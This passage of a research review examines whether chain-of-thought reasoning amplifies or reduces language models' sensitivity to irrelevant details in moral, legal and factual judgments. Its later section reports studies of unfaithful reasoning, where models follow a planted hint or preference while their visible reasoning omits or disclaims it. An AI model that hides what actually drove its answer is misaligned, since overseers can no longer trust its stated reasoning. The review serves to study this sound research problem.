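Some verdicts changed even without an edit. When the models judged each unaltered post three times, their verdicts disagreed in 8.3% of cases, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits did little beyond this. But three runs have more chances to disagree than two. If a model wavers between two verdicts and gives one of them with probability *p*, three runs disagree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), while two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The random rate for two runs is therefore two-thirds of 8.3%, or about 5.5%. Small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average, so an edit such as adding a sentence about the weather may have had a slight effect. The clearest sign of this is in GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed 7.3% of the time after a small edit, although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9%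 of unaltered posts.

The effect of changing the narrator looks much larger, but the researchers changed the instructions at the same time. The prompt for the original posts asked whether the writer was "the asshole" and used the forum's own labels, while the prompt for the rewritten versions asked for an analysis of an ethical dilemma and used different labels. On a smaller sample, just moving the same instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt, changed 22.5% of verdicts. The new instructions might therefore account for much of the 21% to 27% effect.

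The comments on the narrator had some odd effects. Mentioning that other people disapproved increased verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points, and having the narrator insist on being right increased them by 1.9 points. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When his closing question became a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. This might be a fair response to someone who shows no doubt. In another post, the same kind of edit deleted the narrator's admission of feeling bad about an outburst, and remorse is arguably relevant to blame.

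Verdicts changed most often when the case was unclear. Across all the alterations, 54% of the verdicts that found nobody at fault changed, compared with 9% of the verdicts against the other party.

### Explanation before or after blame

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked the four models to explain first and judge afterwards. On 100 unaltered posts, this order disagreed with the verdict-first order in 22.8% of comparisons. Claude changed least, at 13%, and Qwen most, at 30%. Random variation accounts for part of this. The sample also contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, as judged by GPT-4.1, so clear verdicts against the other party made up a smaller share than in the full collection. The rate for typical posts is probably lower.

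Models blamed only one side in 67.2% of cases when they explained before giving a verdict, compared with 71.0% when they gave the verdict first. So the order affected verdicts overall, but that doesn't show whether explaining first made the models more sensitive to a sentence about the weather.

The researchers tested whether the two orders disagreed more often on some kinds of altered post than on others, and found limited evidence that they did (p = 0.04). The result would not be significant after correcting for just this test and a similar one they ran on another prompt format. The test also doesn't measure how order changed the effect of a detail. If a detail turned the same verdicts against the narrator under both orders, the orders would agree as often as before, even though the detail had a large effect. If it affected only one order, agreement could go up or down. To measure how the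 effect depended on order, the researchers would have to count how often adding the detail changed the verdict within each order. But they picked the posts for each type of alteration at random, so the sample doesn't reliably include the original of each altered post. The study therefore leaves open whether explaining first increased or reduced sensitivity to irrelevant details.

They next tested reasoning models, whose verdicts might be expected to depend less on whether the verdict or the explanation comes first, because the models reason before writing either. Reasoning made verdicts hardly any more stable across three prompt formats: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking on and 67.8% with it off. The figures were 61.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 58.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

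Another model read 9,831 of the reasoning texts and labelled those in which the original model rechecked its judgement. The paper reports very different rates of rechecking, 45.8% in its main results and 85.6% in an appendix, where only 28.4% of the texts contained a check serious enough to change the outcome. When a model rechecked its judgement of a post under all three formats, its verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck the same posts, which suggests that hard cases prompted both the rechecking and the changes of verdict, so rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement. The labels also don't record whether a model mentioned the added detail, so they can't show how the detail was used in the reasoning.

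### An unpleasant encounter before a moral choice

Bad moods shouldn't affect a verdict either. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put a short story about an unrelated experience before each moral question. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. A neutral story is about untangling your hair after a party, and a pleasant one is about a quiet Saturday breakfast. The word "Later" then introduces the moral question.

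In the first experiment, models chose between two actions in 687 situations where one was clearly right (for example, helping the victim of a hit-and-run). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table shows the average probability they gave to the right action.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
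| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

A story about hair lowered Llama's figure by 21 points, and the unpleasant stories lowered it by another 9, so most of the fall has nothing to do with unpleasantness. The other three models changed by at most two or three points. But size doesn't guarantee resistance, since a much larger version of Gemma fell from 99.0% to 87.9% after an unpleasant story.

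On dilemmas with no clearly right answer, the stories changed the models' probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 points in either direction. For every model except Llama, the change was larger than in the clear-cut situations. Neutral stories had nearly as much effect as unpleasant ones, which means that much of the change came from the extra text itself rather than its mood.

Shaw and colleagues then turned on reasoning in Qwen3 4B for the clear-cut situations, using two random stories of each kind per situation. The design is small but fully crossed. The table shows the probability of the right action, and its last column shows the percentage-point change from a neutral story to an unpleasant one.

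| Condition | No story | Neutral | Unpleasant | Unpleasant minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 98.3% | 98.9% | 95.4% | −3.5 |
| With reasoning | 99.5% | 99.0% | 94.6% | −4.4 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning did not substantially reduce the stories' effect, because the average change from having no story, ignoring direction, was 5.0 points without reasoning and 5.3 with it. Other averages suggest that reasoning may have made things slightly worse. The drop in the probability of the right action from a neutral story to an unpleasant one was 0.9 points larger when the model reasoned, and the drop from no story to an unpleasant one was about two points larger. The researchers didn't test either difference for significance and tested only one small model, so the safest conclusion is that reasoning did not help.

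Qwen's reasoning suggests that the model may have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. In one case involving an untidy roommate, it wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" after the earlier experience, and used this to predict what the person was likely to do. The prompt asked "Which of the following would you do?", which can mean a prediction as well as a moral choice, and a person's mood is relevant to predicting their behaviour. Asking what the person should do would make the story more clearly irrelevant.

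Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably help. With that instruction, the average size of the change after an unpleasant story rose from 3.3 to 5.4 points for Gemma and from 30.7 to 32.1 for Llama, but fell from 1.4 to 1.1 for GPT-4.1.

The stories had far larger effects when models judged other people. In a second experiment, models read about everyday situations and chose between "good", "acceptable" and "wrong", again without reasoning. An unpleasant story raised GPT-4.1's average probability of "wrong" from 55% to 87%, while a neutral story raised it to 61%. Gemma's rose from 51% to almost 100% after an unpleasant story. Anger from an unrelated source similarly makes people blame others more harshly, and accountability weakened that effect in the 1998 experiment. Shaw and colleagues did not vary reasoning in this task, so they did not test whether it would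 weaken the effect in models.

In a third experiment, models judged 250 posts from the same Reddit forum and explained their verdicts afterwards. The unpleasant stories did not shift the verdicts in a consistent direction: GPT-4.1's probability of blaming the narrator rose from 8% to 12%, while Qwen's fell from 55% to 37%. Yet the moral themes in the explanations, such as fairness or loyalty, typically changed by less than two points, so someone who read only the explanations would have been unlikely to notice that the stories had affected the verdicts.

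### A sympathetic war crimes defendant

Courts are more explicit than everyday morality about which facts should count. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding the crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

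The researchers used materials from an earlier experiment on judges. Half the prompts included a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half one that favoured overturning it. In each half, the defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a man who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times, at a temperature of 0.7.

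GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 decisions when precedent favoured it, and about 22 percentage points less often when precedent favoured overturning it. The defendant's character made no significant difference, although the model upheld the unsympathetic man's convictions about six percentage points less often, the opposite of what sympathy would produce. By contrast, the 31 American federal judges in the earlier experiment had been more lenient to the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran also tested many other models and largely confirmed the result.

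The trial judgment and precedent were too long for GPT-4o's context window, so the model worked from its own summaries of them. This can't explain why the defendant's character had no apparent effect, because the details about him appeared in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which the model received in full. But with 50 decisions for each defendant, the results can't rule out a few points of leniency towards the sympathetic one. They also come from a single case, so they might not extend to one where the law is less clear or the judge has more discretion.

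Every prompt asked for a one-paragraph rationale as well as a decision, so the experiment can't show whether giving reasons helped GPT-4o to ignore the defendant's character or whether it would have done so anyway. The rationales read as a court would want, mentioning precedent in 99% of cases and the tribunal's statute in 76%, and never appealing to sympathy. But the human judges didn't mention sympathy either, even though it seems to have affected their decisions, so its absence from GPT-4o's rationales is weak evidence that sympathy had no effect. GPT-4o's decisions are better evidence, because they stayed much the same when the defendant changed.

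Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. Its decisions still did not differ significantly between the two defendants. In its rationales, GPT-4o now often mentioned the sympathetic man's work for reconciliation but rejected it as a reason for leniency. It wrote in one that his efforts were notable but that "they do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". The instruction also weakened the influence of the precedent, a relevant factor, which no longer made a clear difference to the decisions.

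## Why writing out reasons could raise or lower the weight of irrelevant evidence

Written reasoning has increased the influence of irrelevant evidence in some experiments and reduced it in others. At least four processes could explain this, and several may occur in the same reply. When a model predicts Robert's grades from his three hours of study and his tennis:

- It may repeat the tennis in its reasoning, which makes the tennis more prominent in the text that the prediction depends on.
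- It may look for a use for every fact in the prompt, because most of the problems it was trained on contained only useful ones.
- It may already favour a prediction that the tennis has shifted, and write reasons to defend it.
- It may write that the tennis is irrelevant and set it aside.

An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by editing the reasoning before the model gives its prediction, while leaving the mention of tennis in the prompt. One edit would delete every sentence about tennis from the reasoning. Another would replace those sentences with the bare statement that Robert plays tennis. The table shows how each edit should change the effect of the mention of tennis on the prediction.

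| Process | Sentences about tennis deleted | Bare mention instead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the fact | Smaller effect | Similar effect |
| Finding a use for every fact | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Defending a favoured answer | Little change | Little change |
| Setting the fact aside | Larger effect | Larger effect |

It is hard to measure a sentence's influence by editing a model's reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that a model often rewrites a deleted idea a few sentences later, so they deleted it repeatedly until it stopped reappearing. They also inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were considering whether to expose someone's secret. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated often had a large effect. An experimenter who inserts a handwritten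 remark about tennis might therefore underestimate the influence of a similar remark generated by the model.

### Repetition and attention

In the image tests of *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, GPT-5 mentioned the irrelevant detail in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. But a model that has mistaken a detail for evidence will naturally mention it, so the mention may be a result of the error rather than its cause.

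Macar and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of mentioning a fact. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and restarted its reasoning from each sentence to see how that sentence changed the chance that it would say yes. Sentences about facts unrelated to the job, such as a candidate speaking both English and Spanish, often lowered that chance. This resembles dilution, although the sentences may also have included a judgement about the fact instead of only repeating it.

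Mentioning something may not be enough to give it weight. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judged the work of AI agents after reading a note about it. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler of equal length, while a note that stated a verdict had a much larger effect. However, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found that restating the facts made two of three Qwen models give more weight to the sources' past reliability. That evidence is relevant, so repetition may add weight to facts that a model already has some reason to use, but not to everything it repeats.

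A model's attention weights show roughly how much it draws on each earlier token as it computes the next one. Lee and colleagues examined these weights in a small Qwen reasoning model on the fruit-counting questions with mathematical distractors, and found that the model gave the distractors far more attention when it answered wrongly. They acknowledge that a model may also attend to a distractor in order to rule it out as irrelevant.

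In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the model's attention to stray details in the worked examples that accompany a question. In one case, the example said that a jar held 160 quarters, and Llama-3-8B then used 160 in a problem about jars of sprinkles. Their method finds tokens in the examples that have taken in little information from the surrounding text, and stops the model from drawing on them directly as it writes. This raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, from 40.9% to 46.9%, a gain of 15 questions out of 254. On GSM8K, the gain was under one point. The much larger Llama-3-70B gained 0.4 points on AQuA and nothing on GSM8K. Excess attention to stray details therefore seems to cause some errors, at least in a small model.

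### Finding a use for every fact

If a model tends to find a use for every fact, its reasoning should treat the tennis as relevant, for instance as a sign of discipline. The people who expected an interview in 1989 did this when they interpreted Robert's cheerfulness as superficiality. But the tennis should matter less to a model trained on problems with surplus facts, or to one whose prompt shows that someone picked the facts at random.

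An example in *DeCoT* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows how an irrelevant fact can enter a model's reasoning. GPT-3.5 was asked where a heavy metal band that collaborated on "Judgment Night" was formed. The supplied text gave the answer, Brooklyn, but also mentioned a different heavy metal band, formed in Jakarta. In its third step, the model switched to the Jakarta band, whose description matched the wording of the question. Every statement in the reasoning was true, so checking the facts would not have exposed the mistake. Wu and colleagues instead changed facts in the supplied text and preferred reasoning whose answer changed with them. With Flan-T5, an older Google model, this raised the average share of exactly correct answers on four datasets from 24.0% to 29.5%.

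The training explanation is plausible but has little direct support. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples that included distractors, its average score with hard distractors fell from 24.6 to 16.7. They attribute the drop to the loss of abilities the model already had. In *Robust Knowledge Editing*, discussed below, a model trained without distractor samples scored only 1.4 points lower on questions with four distractors. Neither result shows why models use surplus facts, because both concern training added to an existing model. A proper test would be to train two models from the start, one on problems that contain only useful facts and one on problems with extra ones.

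### Defending a favoured answer

Wan and colleagues designed their confirmation-bias study to detect this process. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, most of them about everyday knowledge, and treated each model's direct answer as its prior belief. For each option, they averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens, then rescaled the results into probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that add up to 1. They measured the strength of the belief by normalised entropy:

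$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i$$

This is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one option and 1 if it spreads the probability evenly, so a low value means a strong belief.

They then examined how the model wrote its reasons separately from how it used them. Four other language models read each question with the reasons and voted on which answer the reasons supported. If the chosen answer matched the model's direct answer, the reasons had reinforced its prior belief. If the chosen answer matched the model's final answer, the model had followed its reasons.

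When Mistral-7B's beliefs were stronger, the reasons it wrote tended to focus on the answer they supported and do less to rule out the others. On questions where the model was more confidently wrong at the start, its final accuracy was much lower, but it still followed its reasons nearly as often. Most of the additional errors therefore arose while it was writing the reasons.

Belief also affected how the model used the reasons. When Mistral was more confident, the quality of its reasons had less effect on how much they raised the probability of the answer they supported. Wan and colleagues then gave each of two models reasons written by the other, choosing cases where the reasons contradicted the receiving model's direct answer. The table shows how often the receiving model adopted the answer the reasons supported.

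| Questions | Author → reader | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | Mistral → OLMo | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| Everyday knowledge | OLMo → Mistral | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | Mistral → OLMo | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | OLMo → Mistral | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

This resistance may be partly sensible, since a confident answer is more likely to be right and the other model's reasons may have been wrong. The rest of the evidence is correlational, and Wan and colleagues added no irrelevant facts. Their results make it likely that reasoning will preserve a shift the tennis has already caused, but don't show that reasoning would enlarge it.

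In an earlier study, reasoning seemed to strengthen an irrelevant preference. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 14,042 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread almost evenly over the labels A to D. They first measured the probability the model gave each label when the question and options had no content. For each real question, they asked the model whether each option was the most correct and took the option with the highest probability of a yes as its answer.

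Without reasoning, the model favoured answer label C. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", it chose C almost every time and never chose D. The labels' baseline probabilities accounted for 68% of the variance in its choices without reasoning and 93% with it. Accuracy fell from 38.0% to 35.6% with reasoning. Moore and colleagues suspected that the model settled on an answer early and then reinforced it.

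The remedy was to have the model reason about each option separately, starting with a sentence such as "Let's evaluate choice B step by step", and then judge only that option. The baseline probabilities then accounted for 35% of the variance, and accuracy rose to 42.8%. The model's choices were also spread across the four labels almost as evenly as the correct answers were.

This is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it appears. The model tended to avoid the labels with the highest baseline probabilities, whereas rationalisation would favour them, and Moore and colleagues could not explain why. Each correlation compared only four labels. They also stopped the reasoning after 100 tokens, so the model often may not have reached a conclusion before they asked for its answer.

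A more direct test is whether the reasoning steps affect the answer, since a model that only writes reasons for an answer already fixed could reach it without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that adding a suggested answer sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer. The number fell even in the 37 of 100 examples where the model had given the same answer without the suggestion, so a change of answer can't explain the drop. It barely changed in the five examples where the model did not follow the suggestion.

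### Setting the fact aside

Reasoning could also protect a model by letting it separate useful facts from useless ones. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) describes a model trained to do this in explicit stages, including judging relevance and applying the relevant facts. The researchers also trained versions with a stage missing and a version that learned only to give answers. The table shows their accuracy.

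| Training | No distractors | Four distractors | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 93.8% | 87.5% | 6.3 |
| No relevance stage | 88.8% | 80.4% | 8.4 |
| No application stage | 87.8% | 73.7% | 14.1 |
| Answers only | 92.0% | 38.4% | 53.6 |

Distractors did almost nine times as much damage to the model trained only on answers as to the one trained on every stage. This is the largest protective effect of reasoning in any of these experiments, though it compares models with different training. Removing the relevance stage barely changed the damage, so explicitly labelling facts as irrelevant can't account for most of the protection. The remaining stages may have led the model to select the facts it needed and so ignore distractors without labelling them.

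Recognising what matters also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record than the other. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the sources' records made no difference to its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and its choices reversed completely when the records were swapped. The researchers asked each model to identify the better source in one conversation and to choose between the reports in another, so Qwen might have used the records more if it had written down which source was better just before choosing.

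### Why the reasons can't settle the matter

What a model wrote about the tennis may not show which process occurred, because a verdict can depend on a cue that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues showed this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and suggestions such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the suggestion made the model more likely to give the suggested wrong answer. For each question, they chose one reasoning text that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the text off after each sentence in turn, added each resulting opening to the same question without the suggestion, and had the model finish it 100 times.

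The longer the opening, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The professor's opinion had evidently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a suggestion. So the text helped carry the suggestion's influence to the answer. It could still have been a defence of a favoured answer, because a one-sided argument can persuade a reader who never saw the suggestion.

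*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) repeated this test with the same model on 40 reasoning texts about medical questions. Half came from prompts with fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and half from prompts that only asserted the answer. The typical text had made the wrong answer more likely than not about 35% of the way through when the prompt gave fabricated evidence, compared with 72% when it only asserted the answer. The study had no comparable texts from prompts without a cue, so the 72% figure may partly reflect how late models normally commit to an answer.

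The cue that influenced GPT-5.4 the most was also the one its visible responses mentioned least often. The model adopted the wrong answer 49% of the time after a bare assertion and 21% of the time after fabricated evidence. In a subset of the questions, its visible response omitted the assertion in 87% of cases and the fabricated evidence in 52%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, divided a suggestion's effect into two parts. Write *x* for the prompt without the suggestion and *x*ₕ for the prompt with it, and *c* and *c*ₕ for the reasoning the model wrote in each case. If *p* is the probability of the suggested answer, then, averaged over questions,

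$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)$$

$$\text{effect through the reasoning}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

When the suggestion came from a professor, reasoning that didn't mention it still raised the probability of the suggested answer in all three small models tested. The suggestion's direct effect was often about as large. When the prompt gave the answer away in its metadata, most of the influence was direct. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written after such a hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer, as would be expected if the model were resisting the hint without mentioning it. The model used to check for mentions had a recall of only 31%, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

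A model can also disclaim an influence and still follow it. In one example from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B read material with a planted conservative preference, wrote "We need to be neutral" in its reasoning, and then took the conservative side of a political question. Its answer flipped when the planted preference was reversed. This is a single selected example, but it shows why a sentence dismissing the tennis is weak evidence that the tennis had no effect.

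### What this means for instructions

If repeating irrelevant facts gives them more weight, asking a model to list them and explain why each one doesn't matter could backfire. It would be safer to remove them before the reasoning starts, for example by having one run of the model select the relevant facts and a second make the prediction from those alone. Kemmelmeier's participants stopped showing dilution only after they had removed the irrelevant facts. However, Kraishan's instruction to restate every number reduced anchoring slightly, if at all, which is some evidence against repetition being harmful.

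If a model tries to use every fact in a prompt, the prompt writer needs to give it a reason to expect irrelevant ones, for example by explaining that a program selected the details at random or by stating what the verdict should depend on. Stating the criterion may help more than telling the model it can ignore irrelevant details, which helped only a little in the school problems. In Raiyan's donation experiment, the utilitarian instruction removed the gap that the standard step-by-step instruction had widened.

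Neither instruction would help much if the mention of tennis had already shifted the answer that the model then defends. Telling the model to think harder might only produce more reasons for the same prediction. The remedy that Moore and colleagues tested is more promising in that case because it makes the model consider each possible answer separately.

If models can ignore irrelevant facts but often don't, they may need a rule for weighing evidence as well as a request to judge its relevance. When Zhang and colleagues added such a rule to an organised record of the evidence, the influence of the sources' past reliability rose by 39 and 47 points in the two larger Qwen models. But past reliability was relevant, and it may be harder to make models rely less on an irrelevant fact. Lee and colleagues found that a prompting method designed for finding information in long texts raised Qwen3-4B's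 score with hard distractors only from 24.6 to 25.0. Training that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and training that also rewarded identifying the useful information raised it to 33.4.

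## Whether models follow the human pattern

If reasoning went wrong in models for the same reasons as in people, psychology experiments could show in advance which questions a model should answer directly. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on six tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They adapted the tasks for models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared direct answering with chain-of-thought prompting.

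| Task | What harms people | Models with chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | Trying to state the rules | Seven of eight got worse, by 2 to 23 points |
| Recognising a face | Describing it in words | All six got worse, by 2 to 14 points |
| Learning labels for vehicles when a simple rule has exceptions | Explaining the labels | All three took more than twice as long |
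| Spotting that two statements are inconsistent | Explaining how both could be true | Mixed: GPT-4o gained 23 to 43 points, Claude 3 Opus lost 3 to 8 |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | Thinking in words instead of imagining the movement | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four flats from many facts | Deliberating | Mostly better |

In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings and had to decide whether a new one followed the same rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned (guessing would score 50%). In one reply, it wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, although several had five, and rejected a correct string for having six.

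The largest fall in the paper, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. Liu and colleagues couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared its score of 57.7% with the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored on the same 440 questions when answering directly. Differences in training could explain part of that gap. But on a subset of the questions, GPT-4o's own score fell to 62.5% when it reasoned, so reasoning probably explains most of the gap.

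In the vehicle task, the model guessed the labels of ten vehicles, was shown the correct answers and went through the list again, up to 15 times. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when answering directly and 12.5 when reasoning. With reasoning, it stopped improving at eight out of ten, the score it would get by always following the 80% rule. Explicitly instructing the model to match licence plates removed the disadvantage of reasoning.

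Two of the tasks contained irrelevant evidence. Each vehicle had three features unrelated to its label, and many of the 80 statements about each flat were neutral. But every condition of the main experiments included these details, so the results can't show whether reasoning changed their influence. GPT-4o's mistake with the vehicles also came from an informative feature, so it differs from the error of using Robert's tennis.

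### When human results transfer

Liu and colleagues argue that a human result should transfer to models if they share the limitation that causes it. Faces and complicated grammars are hard to describe in words, and explaining things in words encourages simple rules. Those limits plausibly apply to both people and models. In the other three tasks, people and models have different limits. The people in the logic experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have been trained on a great deal of it. People can imagine tilting a cup, but models probably have no experience of movement to draw on, whether they reason or not. People saw each fact about the flats for only four seconds, while models could reread them all.

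This account fits the results, but six tasks are a weak test of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the last three tasks for models may instead have removed whatever caused the harm. They also compared their 50 results with 378 published comparisons of direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from that collection had a larger average fall in performance than theirs. This overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and so aren't independent. Still, choosing tasks on which thinking harms people seems to be a better way to find failures than choosing at random.

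The account makes no clear prediction about Robert, because no one knows why accountability magnified dilution in people. If people diluted more because a rounded written impression has to include every fact, models could have the same problem. If they did so because they worried about seeming careless in an interview, models may have no equivalent worry.

### Five effects side by side

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) reports another test of neutral facts in models, one that resembles dilution. The researchers gave five models a clinical scoring system, such as one that classes a patient as high risk at two points or more, and pairs of patients with incomplete records. In each pair, the known facts already settled one patient's classification, while the missing facts could still change the other's. The model had to pick the settled case, with reasoning off or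 on. The researchers then added a sentence irrelevant to the score, for instance about a drug allergy, to one of the records.

They measured how strongly an addition attracted the model to the record that contained it:

$$\text{attraction}=\text{error rate}_{\text{added to unsettled case}}-\text{error rate}_{\text{added to settled case}}$$

The table gives attraction in percentage points, calculated from the published error rates. A negative value means that the added fact made a case look less settled, much as the tennis makes three hours of study look less conclusive. The last two columns show the effect of adding a fact that does count towards the score but doesn't change whether either case is settled.

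| Model | Irrelevant sentence, no reasoning | Irrelevant sentence, reasoning | Scored fact, no reasoning | Scored fact, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −21 | 0 | +29 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −17 | −1 | +17 | +19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −36 | −10 | +27 | +19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −34 | +3 | +8 | +13 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −19 | −4 | +14 | +18 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the effect of the irrelevant sentence in every model. Part of the reduction is a floor effect, since reasoning also made errors much rarer. But that can't fully explain the reduction for Claude Opus 4.5, which still made enough errors with reasoning for a scored fact to shift its choices by 19 points. The small increases in the last column could be chance, since there were only 120 pairs and one reply to each.

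The sentence about an allergy describes the same patient as the useful facts, so reasoning doesn't magnify every irrelevant detail that is on topic. However, the prompt listed everything that counts towards the score, so a model that reasons can check the allergy against the list, which it can't do for Robert's grades because no such list is given. The scored facts, which looked relevant but didn't answer the question, kept most or all of their influence in four of the five models.

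The next table compares people and models on five kinds of irrelevant influence.

| Influence | Justification in people | Justification in models | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts | Raised it | Lowered it in two experiments, raised it slightly in another | No: people expected an interview, models wrote reasons |
| Likeable parties before a judge | Lowered it | Unknown: GPT-4o showed no effect but always gave reasons | Nearly: models need a condition without reasons |
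| Identified victims | Unknown: sums or a short lesson lowered it, without any justification | Raised by a standard step-by-step instruction, removed by a utilitarian one | No |
| Incidental anger | Lowered it | Little change in one small model after unpleasant stories | No: people were accountable, and the stories weren't only about anger |
| Anchors | Unknown: the human experiments described earlier didn't use them | No consistent change | No human result to compare |

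The human results in the table are less certain than they appear. A much larger experiment found no dilution in predicted grades, and replications found no general preference for identified victims.

For likeable parties, the human pattern also depends on which people are tested. Posner and Saran note that students had decided the same war crimes appeal as the federal judges. Like GPT-4o, the students followed precedent and were not influenced by sympathy. Repeating the GPT-4o experiment with half the prompts asking only for a decision would give the closest match between the human and model research. Liu made the same comparison with Chinese judges, although the stimulus made them dislike a defendant rather than sympathise with him.

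Hardship stories also have little effect on models when a clear rule settles the case. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) asked eight models to make decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage for an applicant with a credit score of 672 when the rule required 680. They added either a vivid account of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length. The difference in approvals was close to zero (Cohen's *h* = 0.003), and it stayed negligible when they removed the instruction to ignore the story. They contrast this with effects of 0.3 to 0.8 in people, but those figures come from other experiments with different tasks.

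Models behave differently when they play a character. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors with assigned ideological profiles. The models were harsher towards defendants from opposite backgrounds and more lenient towards those who resembled their assigned characters. This resembles findings about human juries, but a model told to be a partisan juror may just be following its instructions.

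Chain-of-thought prompting can make a model's judgments resemble people's more on one measure but less on another. When Dettki and colleagues tested models on causal stories, it brought the models that had agreed least with the students closer to them, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85. In many models it also strengthened explaining away, which was already stronger than in the students.

### An audience versus a page of writing

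The experiments behind the row on neutral facts varied different things, though that row appears to show the sharpest disagreement between people and models. Tetlock and Boettger had everyone write down their thoughts and varied only whether they expected an interview, whereas chain-of-thought experiments vary whether the model writes out its reasoning and don't mention an interview. The table shows who was in each condition.

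| | No interview announced | Interview announced |
|---|---|---|
| No written thoughts | Models answering directly | Neither |
| Written thoughts first | Models with chain-of-thought prompting; half of the 1989 participants | The other half of the 1989 participants |

The two sets of experiments share only one condition, writing without an interview, so they measure different effects. The human experiments compare writing with and without an expected interview (the bottom row), while the model experiments compare writing with not writing when no interview is expected (the left column). Both results could hold for people and models. Writing reasons might help a judge dismiss the tennis, and expecting an interview might then make the same judge find a use for it.

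Comparing chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering doesn't vary the audience, because both kinds of answer go to the same user. A model arguably always has an audience, since its replies go to users and developers train models partly on people's ratings. Chain-of-thought prompting might therefore be closer to the accountable condition than it looks. To test the effect of an audience, researchers would have to change what they tell the model about its audience in the prompt.

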